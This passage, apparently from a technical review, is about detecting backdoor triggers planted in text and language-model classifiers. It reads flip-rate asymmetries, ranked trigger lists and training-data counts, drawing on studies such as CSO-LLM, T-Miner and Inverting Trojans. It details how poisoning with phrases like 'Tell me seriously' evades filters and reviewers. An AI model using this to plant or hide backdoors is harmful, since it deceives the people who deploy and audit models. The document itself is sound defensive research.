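In this example, a word needs a push of 2.8 to flip 90% of the A texts and 5.3 to flip 90% of the B texts. These pushes multiply the odds by 16 and 197. A word like "awful" could plausibly be 16 times as common under one label as under the other, but few words are 197 times as common.

The size of the difference depends on how strongly harmless words push the classifier. If the pushes of 30,000 harmless words follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 80 of them will have a flip rate of 90% or more from A to B. The chance of finding any that do so from B to A is about 1 in 500. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the expected numbers are about 950 from A to B and 6 from B to A. A planted trigger with a push of 8 would therefore be listed with many harmless words if the list ranked flip rates from A to B, but with very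 few if it ranked them from B to A.

A high flip rate in the easy direction is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and the same rate in the resistant direction is stronger evidence. This is an inference from a simple model, and nobody seems to have tested it directly, for example by planting the same trigger in each direction and counting the natural triggers that rank beside it.

The inference also depends on three assumptions that can fail. The first is that a word's push is the same in every text, which is only roughly true of neural networks. The second is that margins vary equally for both labels. If the standard deviation for B were 3, a push of 2 would flip 25% of the B texts instead of 2%, despite their high average margin. The third is that the planted trigger is much stronger than ordinary words, so a weak backdoor could be hard to distinguish from them in either list.

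The most doubtful assumption is that harmless words push equally hard in both directions. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) found that data with one dominant label often have more features (for a text, these could be its words) that point towards that label. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then gives the weak features too much weight, at least in the logistic classifiers that the paper examined. That would make it even easier to flip texts to the common label. But if the vocabulary contains very strong harmless words for the direction in which texts are harder to flip, a high flip rate there is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it would be if the assumption held.

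### Two tests on sentiment classifiers

Arockiaraj and colleagues used Wallace and colleagues' gradient search to find three-word triggers for SST, and the results look almost perfectly balanced. "Sucks lifeless lifeless" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%, and "vividly thought-provoking captivating" lowered it on negative reviews from 89.3% to 9.3%. These accuracies correspond to 38 of 444 positive reviews and 40 of 428 negative ones, a difference well within the range of chance. But triggers this strong would hide any imbalance. Their other ways of choosing words reveal more:

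| How they chose the words | Accuracy left on positive reviews | Accuracy left on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Best of a random sample | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Obvious words ("bad", "positive"), repeated | 37.8% | 47.2% |
| Frequent words under the target label | 38.1% | 44.2% |
| Small gradient step, then the nearest word | 68.0% | 39.0% |

Positive reviews were easier to flip in four of the five rows and in all five further variants of the search, the strongest of which reduced accuracies to 4% and 12%. The natural triggers that Tao and colleagues use as examples fit this pattern: "tomatoes" alone flipped reviews to negative, while flipping them to positive took a three-word trigger.

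The SST model's errors before insertion suggest that it doesn't lean towards "negative". It misclassified 9.0% of the positive reviews and 10.7% of the negative ones, so positive reviews didn't start out closer to the boundary. The more likely explanation for the unequal flip rates is that the negative words are stronger. However, each row compares different words, and "bad bad bad" may be a better choice than repeating "positive". Measuring a lean would require inserting the same neutral words into both sets of reviews.

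The Flan-T5 experiment in *CSO-LLM* shows how an imbalance can mislead a reviewer who is looking for a backdoor. Li and colleagues assume that the reviewer has the model and a small set of clean examples, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. Accuracy on clean test reviews was 92% for the clean model and 90.9% for the poisoned one, so it gave little warning. The table compares the candidate triggers by M, where a lower value means a stronger push:

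| Candidates | Clean, to positive | Clean, to negative | Poisoned, to positive | Poisoned, to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest single word | 0.306 | 0.084 | 0.241 | 0.064 |
| Average of the ten top-ranked words | 0.375 | 0.199 | 0.411 | 0.439 |
| Strongest three-word sequence | −0.9967 | −0.9836 | −0.9990 | −0.9874 |

In both models, the strongest single word pushes towards "negative" and the strongest three-word sequence pushes towards "positive". The attacker's target was "positive", so taking the label with the strongest candidate as the target would give the right answer for the poisoned model only with three-word sequences. With either length, it would also wrongly identify the clean model as backdoored.

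On average, the top ten words towards "negative" are clearly stronger than those towards "positive" in the clean model, but the two sets are about equal in the poisoned model. Poisoning may have shifted the whole model a little towards "positive", or the two training runs may just have turned out differently. One model of each kind isn't enough to tell which. Either way, someone who had only the poisoned model would see two roughly balanced lists and have no reason for suspicion.

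Li and colleagues also tried a detection rule of this kind on more models. For each label, the rule averages the margins of the five strongest candidates. It then picks the label with the higher average and raises an alarm if that average exceeds 0.9. On Flan-T5-small models trained for SST-2, it raised a false alarm for all 10 clean models. It also identified no poisoned models in any of eight attack settings, where success required naming the right target label. Since it flagged every clean model, it probably also flagged the poisoned ones but named "negative" as the target each time.

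### Several labels

A classifier with K labels has K(K − 1) flip directions, so there are six for the three SNLI labels and 42 for a classifier with seven topics. Each word has a separate effect on each label's score, and whether it flips a text from A to B depends on how much it raises B's score relative to A's. A word can therefore flip many A texts to B just by lowering A's score, and have no effect on texts with label C.

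Unequal flip rates are clearest in a table with one row for each source label and one column for each prediction. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, made one for ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT that they trained on clean SNLI data. They put a single word in front of each hypothesis, either a random word from the dataset or an optimized trigger they had found on another model.

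| True label | Inserted word | Predicted entailment | Predicted neutral | Predicted contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 90.2% | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| Entailment | random | 71.2% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| Entailment | optimized | 25.8% | 32.9% | 41.3% |
| Neutral | none | 7.3% | 86.7% | 6.0% |
| Neutral | random | 6.0% | 84.0% | 10.1% |
| Neutral | optimized | 0.6% | 25.8% | 73.6% |
| Contradiction | none | 1.3% | 7.6% | 91.1% |
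| Contradiction | random | 1.4% | 7.0% | 91.6% |
| Contradiction | optimized | 0.6% | 15.8% | 83.6% |

Before any insertion, the model was about equally accurate on entailments and contradictions, so its error rates did not reveal an imbalance. Inserting random words lowered its accuracy by 19 points on entailments and not at all on contradictions. This difference matters a great deal to a reviewer, although Verma and Agarwal call the influence of random words minimal. If the model still classifies 71% of entailments correctly after a suspicious word is inserted, that word does no more harm than one picked at random.

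Some of this imbalance comes from the task itself. An entailed hypothesis has to follow completely from the premise, so adding a word like "diners" can break the entailment, while adding a word to a false sentence rarely makes it true. Fact-checking has a similar problem. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) searched for triggers in all six directions between supported claims, refuted claims and claims without enough evidence. The triggers for turning "supports" into "refutes" did the most damage, but they also reversed the meaning of the claims, so the change in the classifier's output was partly correct.

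Verma and Agarwal argue that contradictions are hard to flip because of the words they already contain. The five words most closely tied to each label occur 312 times for contradiction, 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment, and a sentence containing one of these words is hard to flip. This is probably only part of the reason. Gururangan and colleagues found that even the most typical contradiction words each appear in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so most contradictions contain none of the top five.

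Arockiaraj and colleagues' SNLI results point to a difference in pushes as well. The best single words from their gradient search lowered accuracy on entailments from 91% to almost zero and on neutral pairs from 88% to 1.4%, but on contradictions only from 80% to 60%. Contradictions had the lowest accuracy to begin with, so going by margins alone they should have been the easiest to flip. Under the normal model, you can work backwards from the accuracies to the size of each push:

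push in standard deviations = Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) − Φ⁻¹(accuracy after)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a number of standard deviations. The word "mars" has a push of 4.4 on entailments and 3.4 on neutral pairs, while the strongest word against contradictions, "joyously", has a push of 0.6. The pushes are therefore unequal, contrary to the assumption, and a reviewer who had looked only at the error rates would have picked the wrong label as the most fragile.

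Arockiaraj and colleagues measured how many texts left their source label, not how many reached the target label. Their gradient search picked "mars" both for turning entailments into contradictions and for turning neutral pairs into entailments. The word is unlikely to do both well, and it probably sends most of the texts to "contradiction". Wallace and colleagues did record where the texts went. In their Decomposable Attention model, "nobody" moved nearly all entailments and 91.5% of neutral pairs to "contradiction". The five triggers they list for contradictions each moved at most 2.9% of them to "entailment", less than the 5.1% that the model mislabelled that way without a trigger.

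In SNLI models, then, texts are easy to flip to "contradiction" and hard to flip to "entailment". A planted trigger aimed at "contradiction" would be hard to tell from "nobody" by its flip rates. A word that moved 90% of the other texts to "entailment" would be much harder to explain by the training data, because searches of clean models have found nothing like it.

Averaging over source labels can hide a backdoor that affects only one of them. With seven labels, M for a given target averages over the six others. If a trigger flips every text from one source label and none from the rest, and the model is always almost certain, M is about (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, the same as for a word with a flip rate of only 17%. Li and colleagues assume an attack on all source labels in their formula, but they note that a simple variation covers a single source-target pair.

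### Baselines for a fair comparison

The error rate before insertion is the simplest baseline. In *WeDef*, a method for cleaning poisoned training data, Jin, Wang and Shang (2022) show that with two labels, a clean model's attack success rate equals 1 minus its accuracy if the trigger has no effect and the model favours neither label. If the model favours one label, overall accuracy gives the wrong baseline, and each source label needs its own. In the worked example above, the error rate is 6.7% for A and nearly zero for B, but averages 3.3% over equal numbers of both.

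Kurita and colleagues' unpoisoned sentiment classifier shows the difference on real data. It misclassified 7.1% of all test sentences, but only 4.2% of the negative ones with trigger words inserted. If about half the test sentences were positive, the classifier must have misclassified roughly 10% of the positive ones.

The next baseline comes from inserting harmless words, as Verma and Agarwal did. Arockiaraj and colleagues' "random" triggers include "pointless sooooo lifeless" because they drew words at random and then kept the most damaging ones. A proper baseline keeps every word drawn and uses the same words for both directions. A couple of hundred words would be enough, and the median flip rate in each direction then measures the effect of an ordinary insertion.

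Without such a neutral condition, it's easy to misread an imbalance. *AMEL* (2026) tested whether a language model's earlier verdicts in a conversation influence its later ones. A history full of "no" verdicts shifted the model's judgments by −0.113, one full of "yes" verdicts shifted them by +0.053, and one with equal numbers of both shifted them by −0.101. Relative to the balanced history, the "no" history adds only about −0.01 and the "yes" history about +0.15, even though the first two figures alone suggest that "no" is about twice as powerful. The balanced history isn't a perfectly neutral baseline, because it also consists of judgments.

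*AMEL* also shows that unequal test items can inflate an imbalance. The ratio between the two effects was about 2.1 using overall averages, but 1.52 using the same items under both conditions. Flip rates in opposite directions can't come from the same texts, since the source labels differ, but the texts can be similar in length and have the same words inserted in the same positions.

A text without content, such as "N/A" or a row of dots, gives a more direct measure of the lean. Naive Bayes assigns an empty text probabilities equal to the label frequencies in the training data. A model with the lean of 1.25 from the example would give label B a probability of 78%. If the probability is close to 50%, the unequal margins more likely come from the texts. Neural networks can give erratic outputs on such unnatural inputs, so it's better to average over several inputs and treat the result as a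 rough guide.

Both labels should have the same number of texts, as in Wang's fixed set of 40 positive and 40 negative sentences. Suppose every word has a true flip rate of 5% in both directions, but the scan uses 10 texts for one label and 100 for the other. Among 30,000 words, about 30 will show a flip rate of 40% or more on the smaller set by chance, and none will on the larger set, so the scan would wrongly suggest that texts with the first label are easier to flip.

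### Unequal flips as a sign of bias

Other researchers have linked unequal flip rates to bias, but have not used the link to detect planted triggers. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) comes closest. Its attack alters words so that the classifier treats them all as one "unknown" token. In one experiment, the attack reduced accuracy to 20% on negative samples, while accuracy on positive samples stayed at 60%. The paper offers a possible explanation using the Enron emails, where 70% of the "unknown" tokens occur in spam. The attack is better at making ordinary email look like spam than the reverse.

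This explanation concerns the bias of a single token, but the attack inserts that token repeatedly, so flipping labels in one direction looks easy in general. The same thing could happen in a vocabulary scan of an older model, where a reviewer who inserts hundreds of rare words may be testing the "unknown" token hundreds of times. BERT splits rare words into pieces, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because many rare words share pieces.

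*Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019) inserted words such as "a", "on" and "of" into 800 tweets and counted how often a classifier changed its answer from non-aggressive to aggressive. The paper treats a flip rate of 1% as significant, because words this common would affect tens of thousands of tweets in a large deployment. But the researchers chose words that the model already associated with aggression, and they counted flips in only one direction. The flip rates therefore measure how those words bias the model, but can't show whether it leans towards "aggressive" in general.

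Even a real bias toward one label across many words doesn't prove that a model is clean, because an attacker can plant such a bias. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a planted bias spread to words that the poisoned texts didn't contain. Similarly, when Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent" as a trigger, the flip rates of other words of praise also rose.

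## Reading the top-ranked words

Flip rates measure how hard a word pushes and in which direction, but not why it pushes. The words themselves offer more evidence. A reviewer can go down the ranked list and ask four questions about each entry:

- Is the word evidence for the target label? "Awful" is, because a person who read it in a review would also lean towards "negative".
- If it isn't evidence, is it typical of the data? "Director" has nothing to do with a film's quality, but film reviews are full of it.
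- Is it rare or meaningless, like "cf"?
- Does it stand alone? Training usually strengthens a whole family of related words, so "awful" tends to appear near "disappointing" and "tedious". A planted word may be the only one of its kind.

A neutral word unrelated to the other top-ranked words is more suspicious than a word of praise that appears among other words of praise. But a reviewer can still mistake a backdoor trigger for a natural bias if it expresses sentiment, or a natural bias for a trigger if the word looks odd.

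### Would a person's judgement change too?

Jin and colleagues turn the question about evidence into a formal condition, which they call the independence requirement. A trigger shouldn't interfere with a model's understanding of the task. For a sentiment classifier, "truck" and "phone" would therefore qualify as triggers, while "happy" and "poor" would not. If B is a model trained on clean data, x a text and w the trigger, the requirement is:

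B(x + w) = B(x)

Only a stealthy attacker has to meet this requirement. In one of the *CSO-LLM* experiments, Li and colleagues planted "magnificent" as a trigger in a sentiment classifier, and it flipped the prediction for every negative review. The requirement also fails for natural triggers. "Tomatoes" is as neutral as "truck", yet it flips the predictions of a film-review model that was presumably clean.

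A reviewer can therefore check separately whether a word would affect a person's judgment and whether it would affect a clean model's prediction. If it affects both, the word is real evidence. If it affects only the clean model's prediction, the word is a natural bias. If it affects neither but does affect the suspect model's prediction, someone probably planted it. A reviewer who has only the suspect model can check only the effect on people, which distinguishes real evidence from the other two kinds of word but can't distinguish a natural bias like "tomatoes" from a planted trigger like "cf".

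Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, tested whether trigger sentences that fool a toxicity classifier would also change people's verdicts. Their attack picks one or two trigger words and has a language model write a fluent sentence around them, which the attacker inserts into a comment. In one example, a sentence about a key to a safe behind a locked door made a classifier label a threat against Wikipedia as non-toxic. The attack succeeded on 86% to 99% of comments, depending on the model and the type of trigger. When the researchers showed comments to crowd workers and asked whether inserting the trigger sentence would change their verdict, only 16% of the answers were yes.

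The paper gives this result as 0.16 ± 0.37. The 0.37 is the standard deviation of yes-or-no answers when 16% of them are yes, not the uncertainty in the 16% itself. If the study used its default of 20 items with at least 20 answers each, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers about the same comment aren't independent. The gap between people and model is far larger than that. It is less clear how much of the 16% the trigger sentences caused, since people also change their minds when they rate the same comment twice. Inserting sentences without trigger words would provide the baseline.

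A reviewer can run a small version of this test on doubtful words. One group of readers labels texts containing the suspect word, and another labels the same texts with a harmless word in its place. If the two groups mostly agree but the suspect word flips 36 of the model's 40 predictions, the word isn't evidence for the label. The test is useful for words like "relief", where readers may differ, but unnecessary for "awful".

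### A planted word that passes for ordinary language

A reviewer could easily miss a backdoor when reading the *CSO-LLM* word lists. The clean film-review model's list for "negative" starts with "awful" and "avoid", and the poisoned model's lists are full of similar everyday praise and criticism.

The planted word "seriously" ranks only 830th, with an M of 0.798. The rough conversion from margins gives it a flip rate of about 10%, compared with 38% for the top-ranked word, "Effective".

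"Seriously" is easier to find in lists of phrases. Li and colleagues also ranked three-word sequences, and "seriously" appears in five of the poisoned model's top 20 for "positive". Only "rivet" appears as often. But in sequences like "MUST seriously rivet" and "Handy seriously rocks", "seriously" reads as an intensifier. The clean model's top 20 contains "thoroughly" four times and "deeply" twice, in much the same role. Someone who knew what clean models produce would therefore have good reason to dismiss "seriously" as a natural bias.

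The lists in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* are shorter and more revealing, because the search first removes words with obvious sentiment and then penalizes those that resemble typical target-label texts. These are the top five words towards "positive" for five models, all poisoned with the same phrase:

| Poisoning | Rank of "seriously" | Other words in the top five, strongest first |
|---|---|---|
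| 0.5% dirty-label | 5 | blast, sănătos, giving, it |
| 0.8% dirty-label | 2 | honest, relief, Fine, found |
| 1% dirty-label | 5 | sănătos, relief, giving, honest |
| 5% clean-label | 4 | relief, thankfully, încredere, Thankfully |
| 7% clean-label | 2 | found, relief, right, going |

"Sănătos" and "încredere" are Romanian for "healthy" and "trust". "Relief" was in the top five in four of the models, almost as often as "seriously". A reviewer normally has just one model and so sees one of these rows. In the model with 5% clean-label poisoning, the other four words all express relief or confidence, so "seriously" stands out. In the model with 7%, "found", "right" and "going" look just as out of place, and a reviewer would have to follow up all of them.

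### A natural word that looks planted

"Tomatoes" is the clearest case of a natural trigger that is easily mistaken for a backdoor. The *CSO-LLM* lists contain less famous examples. Among the poisoned model's top 20 three-word sequences for "negative", the fragment "Translat" appears five times, as often as "seriously" does for "positive". "Verb", "input" and the German word "sorgfältig" ("careful") also recur. All of these look more like words an attacker planted than "seriously" does.

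But the attack targeted "positive", and the clean model's list for "negative" also includes "awful Translat wasted" and "Verb awful waste". Many of these words would fit an instruction, such as one to translate a sentence or label a verb. Flan-T5 learned from many such instructions before it was fine-tuned on film reviews. That earlier training may cause the effect, although nobody seems to have tested this.

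Even several related words can mislead a reviewer. Six of the poisoned model's ten strongest words for "positive" are about competence: "Effective", "eficient", "adept", "Handy", "effectively" and "proficient". These words suit tool reviews better than film reviews, and the clean model's list is mostly about enjoyment. A reviewer might suspect that someone had mixed in data from another source, but the only tampering was the planted phrase.

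Before calling a word meaningless, it helps to check whether it belongs to another language or is a piece of a longer word. Flan-T5's vocabulary includes German, French and Romanian words, and "eficient" is Romanian for "efficient". Li and colleagues trace a similar token, "eficiency", to the way the tokenizer splits "deficiency". They also found that such tokens and the foreign words did not appear among the top-ranked two-word phrases, so checking that list can help rule out some of them as triggers.

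An attacker doesn't need to choose a strange word. In the *CSO-LLM* experiments, ONION, a filter that flags words that make a text less predictable, caught the planted token "mb" but missed "Tell me seriously". Zhang and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate sentences for fluency from 1 to 5. Sentences from their generator averaged 3.84, and real sentences averaged 3.77.

### Why a list of excluded sentiment words fails

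Words like "masterpiece" fill much of the top of the list, but a reviewer can't delete all the natural triggers before reading it because, for most tasks, no complete list of them exists. Standard sentiment dictionaries don't help with a news classifier, whose natural triggers for "sports" could include "nba" and "stadium".

A reviewer could instead use the suspect model to make the list, by giving it each word alone and excluding every word that it scores as strongly positive. Li and colleagues explain that this fails because their poisoned model gives "seriously" alone a probability of at least 0.98 of being positive, so any threshold below that score deletes the planted word along with the natural ones. The backdoor itself probably helps raise that score.

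Excluding a fixed number of words doesn't solve the problem either. "Seriously" ranks 521st by this score, so a cut of 600 words removes it. A cut of exactly 520 would keep it, but a reviewer has no way to know that number. Even then, 309 of the 829 words that rank above "seriously" by M would remain above it. By contrast, the penalty that gives *CSO-LLM* its name, which uses the model's internal activations, lifts the word to second place.

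A model from before fine-tuning is a better judge, provided that the attacker didn't tamper with it. *Inverting Trojans* used the original Flan-T5 to exclude words, and "seriously" survived, so its score for "positive" was at most 0.8. The number of excluded words still depends heavily on the threshold:

| Exclude words that score above | Words removed for "positive" | Words removed for "negative" |
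|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,789 | 727 |
| 0.80 | 3,088 | 1,083 |
| 0.75 | 4,688 | 1,547 |
| 0.70 | 7,038 | 2,182 |
| 0.65 | 10,148 | 3,028 |

The counts rise steadily, with no gap to mark where sentiment words end and neutral words begin. Li and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.80 for "positive" and 0.65 for "negative", each of which removes about 3,000 words. A threshold of 0.65 for "positive" would have removed a third of the vocabulary. Some natural triggers still remained, including positive words in other languages.

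Excluding sentiment words also hides any trigger that an attacker chose from among them, such as "magnificent". Marking these words and reading them as a separate group is safer, because a reviewer can then look for a word of praise that is much stronger than its neighbours.

### When the scan finds only part of the trigger

A scan often recovers only a fragment of a longer trigger. Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021), in *T-Miner*, tested a detector that trains a text generator to propose candidate triggers. It recovered at least one planted word from each of 240 backdoored classifiers, but seldom the whole phrase:

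| Length of the planted trigger | Models | One word recovered | Two words | Three words | Whole trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 60 | 60 | – | – | 60 |
| 2 words | 60 | 44 | 16 | – | 16 |
| 3 words | 60 | 40 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 words | 60 | 41 | 17 | 2 | 0 |

In one restaurant-review model the trigger was "white stuffed meatballs", but the search recovered only "stuffed". It combined that word with others to form candidates such as "goto stuffed wonderful", which looks like clumsy praise for a restaurant. This candidate flipped 98% of the test texts, which were strings of random words that the model had labelled negative. One of the candidates behind T-Miner's three false alarms on clean models was "delicious gem phenomenal". "Delicious" occurs in 20% of the positive training reviews, and Azizi and colleagues describe such combinations as inherent triggers of the dataset. A reviewer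 could easily attribute both candidates to natural bias, even though the first came from a backdoor.

The way to tell them apart is to take the candidate to pieces and then try to complete the suspicious part:

1. Remove the words that are evidence for the label, here "wonderful", and measure how much of the flip rate remains. Then test the other words one at a time, on texts that the scan didn't use.
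2. Put each neutral fragment into a few hundred ordinary phrases from the same field. For "stuffed" in restaurant reviews, these would include dishes like stuffed peppers and stuffed meatballs.
3. If none of the phrases works, add every word in the vocabulary before and after the fragment. With 30,000 words and 40 texts this takes 2.4 million runs of the model, the same as the scan of single words for two labels described earlier.
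4. Keep the 20 best pairs and extend them by another word.

*Inverting Trojans* shows what the last two steps can produce. For the model with 7% clean-label poisoning, all eight of the best pairs contained "seriously", and "Tell seriously" ranked first. "Gives seriously" ranked second, and the list also included "does seriously", "means seriously" and "makes seriously", probably because many verbs work. That seems more likely than Li and colleagues' suggestion that "gives seriously" ranked second because a "give-away" is a kind of "tell". For the model with 5% clean-label poisoning, the best three-word phrases were "Tell me seriously", "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously". A reviewer who found any of these phrases would have found the backdoor, even without knowing which one the attacker used.

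The result was less clear with 0.5% dirty-label poisoning, where "Overall some treat" ranked first and the planted phrase, "Tell me seriously", ranked second. The first step helps here because "treat" is ordinary praise for a film, while the planted phrase contains no praise to remove. But the absence of praise doesn't prove an attack, since "combined energy efficiency" also contains none and flipped most negative reviews in a clean model.

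A large drop in M from one word to a full phrase doesn't prove there is a backdoor either, because natural words also reinforce each other. In the backdoored model, M falls from 0.798 for "seriously" to −0.9883 for the full trigger. In the clean model, no single word lowers M below 0.306 towards "positive", but "infectious thoroughly incontournable" lowers it to −0.9967.

Some triggers leave no fragment among the top-ranked words for a reader to complete. Zhang and colleagues built triggers that should work only when two words appear together. With ordinary poisoning, each word also had an effect on its own, and BERT correctly classified only 56% to 67% of comments containing just one of them. Adding correctly labeled training texts that contained one of the words raised this accuracy to between 94% and 96%, so a scan of single words would find almost nothing.

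A detector can also correctly flag a backdoored model without finding its trigger. When Azizi and colleagues built triggers from very common words, T-Miner flagged 125 of 150 backdoored models, but in 63 of those it found natural triggers and none of the planted words. Blocking the words it listed for those 63 models would have left their backdoors working.

### How far down to read

When a trigger is a single word, checking the top of the list is usually enough to spot it. In the *CSO-LLM* experiments with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, the planted word "mb" flipped between 85% and 100% of negative reviews. In models with an unrelated backdoor, 20 words of praise such as "outstanding" and "delightful" had a median flip rate of 13% and a maximum of 34%.

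Zhang and colleagues searched for the ideal trigger as a point in the space of BERT's word vectors, then listed the real words closest to it. For triggers made of a noun and a verb at random positions, a planted word came first in 31% of cases, was in the top 10 in 75%, and was in the top 20 in 81%. Most of the gain from reading past the first word came within the top 10. When the attacker had placed the same kind of trigger in fluent sentences, the top 20 contained a planted word in only 25% of cases. These percentages are all close to multiples of one sixteenth, so the samples were probably small.

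A reasonable rule is to read at least the top 20 words in each direction closely, and to continue while the flip rates stay above about 80%. Continuing matters because some lists have many words with high flip rates, as in the *BFClass* scan of IMDb models.

To find phrase triggers, the reader has to go through the list again, faster, looking only for neutral words that could be fragments of a phrase. Skimming about 1,000 words seems reasonable, because "seriously" ranked 830th in the one well-documented case, though another trigger could easily rank lower. This takes a person an hour or two. The aim is to pick out a handful of words worth completing, because a program that tried to complete all of the top 830 would have to test about 50 million pairs.

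Lists of phrases need separate treatment because their scores are too close together to rank. In *CSO-LLM*, the planted phrase "tell me seriously" ranked only 1,892nd among three-word sequences, but its M was −0.9883, compared with −0.9990 for the top sequence. These scores convert roughly to flip rates of 99.4% and 99.95%, a difference of about one text in 200. On a sample of 40 texts, the planted phrase would be practically tied with the 1,891 sequences above it.

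## Checking the training data and comparison models

After reading the ranked list, a reviewer will usually have a few words left that could be either natural biases or planted triggers. The reviewer then has to find out why those words affect the model's output. If the training data is available, the reviewer can read the texts that contain a word and retrain the model without those texts. With only the model, the reviewer can try the word on comparison models, or vary the word and see which variants still affect the output.

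### Looking up the word in the training data

1. Count the training texts that contain the word under each label. Do the same for the phrases it appears in, because a phrase can be one-sided even if the word isn't.
2. Read the texts, or a random hundred of them if there are many. Look for labels that contradict the text, and for the same phrase turning up in many texts where it doesn't fit.
3. Delete the texts, retrain the model with the same settings, and measure the word's flip rate again.
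4. As a control, retrain the model after deleting the same number of random texts with the same labels.

| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| One-sided counts, with varied and correctly labelled texts | A natural bias |
| The same phrase in many texts with false labels | Dirty-label poisoning |
| The same phrase in many texts with correct labels | Clean-label poisoning, or a harmless template such as a website's standard closing line |
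| Few texts, or an even split | A cause outside these data, or too few poisoned texts to tilt the counts |
| After retraining, the word flips no more texts than a harmless word | The deleted texts caused the effect |
| The flip rate stays high after retraining | The effect comes from the pre-trained model, or some of the responsible texts remain |

If a word's effect drops when the model is retrained without the texts that contain it, those texts caused the effect, but they weren't necessarily planted. "Tomatoes" would probably lose its effect if someone deleted every review that mentions it. "Awful" would probably keep most of its effect, because a language model learns the word's meaning during pre-training. Someone has to read the texts to judge whether they look like an attack.

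If an attacker tampered with the pre-trained model, as Kurita and colleagues did, the training data will look clean. The flip rate will stay high no matter what the reviewer deletes from that data, unless they also switch to a different pre-trained model.

### Ranking words by how one-sided they are

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, built a defence that starts from the counts and measures flip rates afterwards. It scores each word by a log-likelihood ratio:

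LLR(w) = ln [ (rate of w in texts with the target label) ÷ (rate of w in all other texts) ]

With two labels, this is the logarithm of the naive Bayes factor for the target label. The defence leaves out very common words such as "and" and "at", ranks the rest by LLR, and keeps a short list of perhaps 100. It then inserts each of these words into the training texts that have the other label and counts how many predictions flip. Since the reviewer doesn't know the target label, the defence repeats this for every label.

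To test it, Raghuram and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-small on 6,920 SST-2 reviews. They added "Seriously." to 181 of the positive ones, which is 5% clean-label poisoning. These were the ten highest-ranked words for "positive":

| Word | Count in positive reviews | Count in negative reviews | LLR | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seriously | 185 | 11 | 2.71 | 90.9% |
| powerful | 36 | 0 | 2.34 | 54.2% |
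| portrait | 35 | 2 | 2.31 | 1.3% |
| solid | 33 | 0 | 2.25 | 39.6% |
| beautifully | 37 | 4 | 2.11 | 36.3% |
| touching | 27 | 1 | 2.05 | 14.7% |
| terrific | 26 | 2 | 2.01 | 47.0% |
| wonderful | 25 | 1 | 1.97 | 19.4% |
| remarkable | 24 | 2 | 1.93 | 6.0% |
| hilarious | 24 | 3 | 1.93 | 46.2% |

The planted word ranks first on both measures. The flip rates were measured on about 3,300 negative reviews, so the gap between 91% and 54% is too large to be chance. "Portrait" shows why the insertion step is necessary, since its counts are almost as one-sided as those of "powerful" but inserting it flips hardly any predictions.

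The gap is persuasive here because the other words are ordinary praise and much weaker. But the paper gives no flip-rate threshold for raising an alarm, and a natural trigger such as "tomatoes" can also reach 90%.

The top rank of "seriously" also depends on how the defence handles small counts. "Powerful" never occurs in a negative review, so its true ratio is infinite. Judging by the published scores, the defence treats any count below about 3 as 3. With a minimum of 1 instead, five of the words in the table would have ranked above "seriously".

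### When the counts miss the trigger

The ranking works much less well for dirty-label poisoning, which needs far fewer texts:

| Poisoning | Poisoned texts | Flip rate of "seriously" | Position in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% clean-label | about 36 | 10% | More than two standard deviations above the mean |
| 3% clean-label | about 109 | 50% | More than two standard deviations above the mean |
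| 5% clean-label | 181 | 91% | 1st |
| 0.2% dirty-label | about 7 | 41% | Close to the mean |
| 0.5% dirty-label | about 17 | over 95% | 639th |
| 1% dirty-label | about 33 | over 95% | 149th |

With 0.5% dirty-label poisoning, the backdoor works almost every time, yet 638 words have more extreme scores than the trigger. The counts in the previous table explain why. Without the 181 poisoned reviews, "seriously" occurs about 4 times under "positive" and 11 times under "negative". Adding seven poisoned reviews brings both counts to 11, and adding 17 raises the positive count to 21, which gives a z of only about 1.5.

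The paper counts the dirty-label ranks from the negative end of the list. Based on the recorded labels, the word should lean towards "positive", so a sign may be reversed in the paper. It's safest to search both ends of the list.

Raghuram and colleagues suggest testing more candidates when the ranking is this poor. Inserting 639 words into 40 texts each takes about 26,000 runs of the model, far fewer than a full vocabulary scan. A reviewer who has already done the scan doesn't need the ranking, because "seriously" will already be near the top by flip rate. Only about 32 training reviews contain the word, and anyone who read them would notice that about 17 are negative reviews with a positive label and "Seriously." tacked on.

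### Deleting the suspicious texts

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, computed a z-score for each word's association with each label and treated a word as suspicious if its z-score was more than 18 standard deviations from the mean. They then deleted the texts that had both a suspicious word and its associated label, and trained a new BERT model on the rest. Their default version also filters on grammatical structure in the same way.

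One attack inserted rare tokens such as "cf" and "mb". Another inserted a sentence, which was "I watched this movie" for SST-2 and "no cross, no crown" for the other datasets. The table gives each trigger's attack success rate, with a model trained on clean data as the baseline:

| Dataset | Trigger | Before filtering | After filtering and retraining | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | rare tokens | 100% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
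| SST-2 | sentence | 100% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| OLID (offensive language) | rare tokens | 99.9% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| OLID | sentence | 100% | 37.1% | 38.5% |
| AG News (news topics) | rare tokens | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| AG News | sentence | 99.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| QNLI (question–sentence pairs) | rare tokens | 100% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
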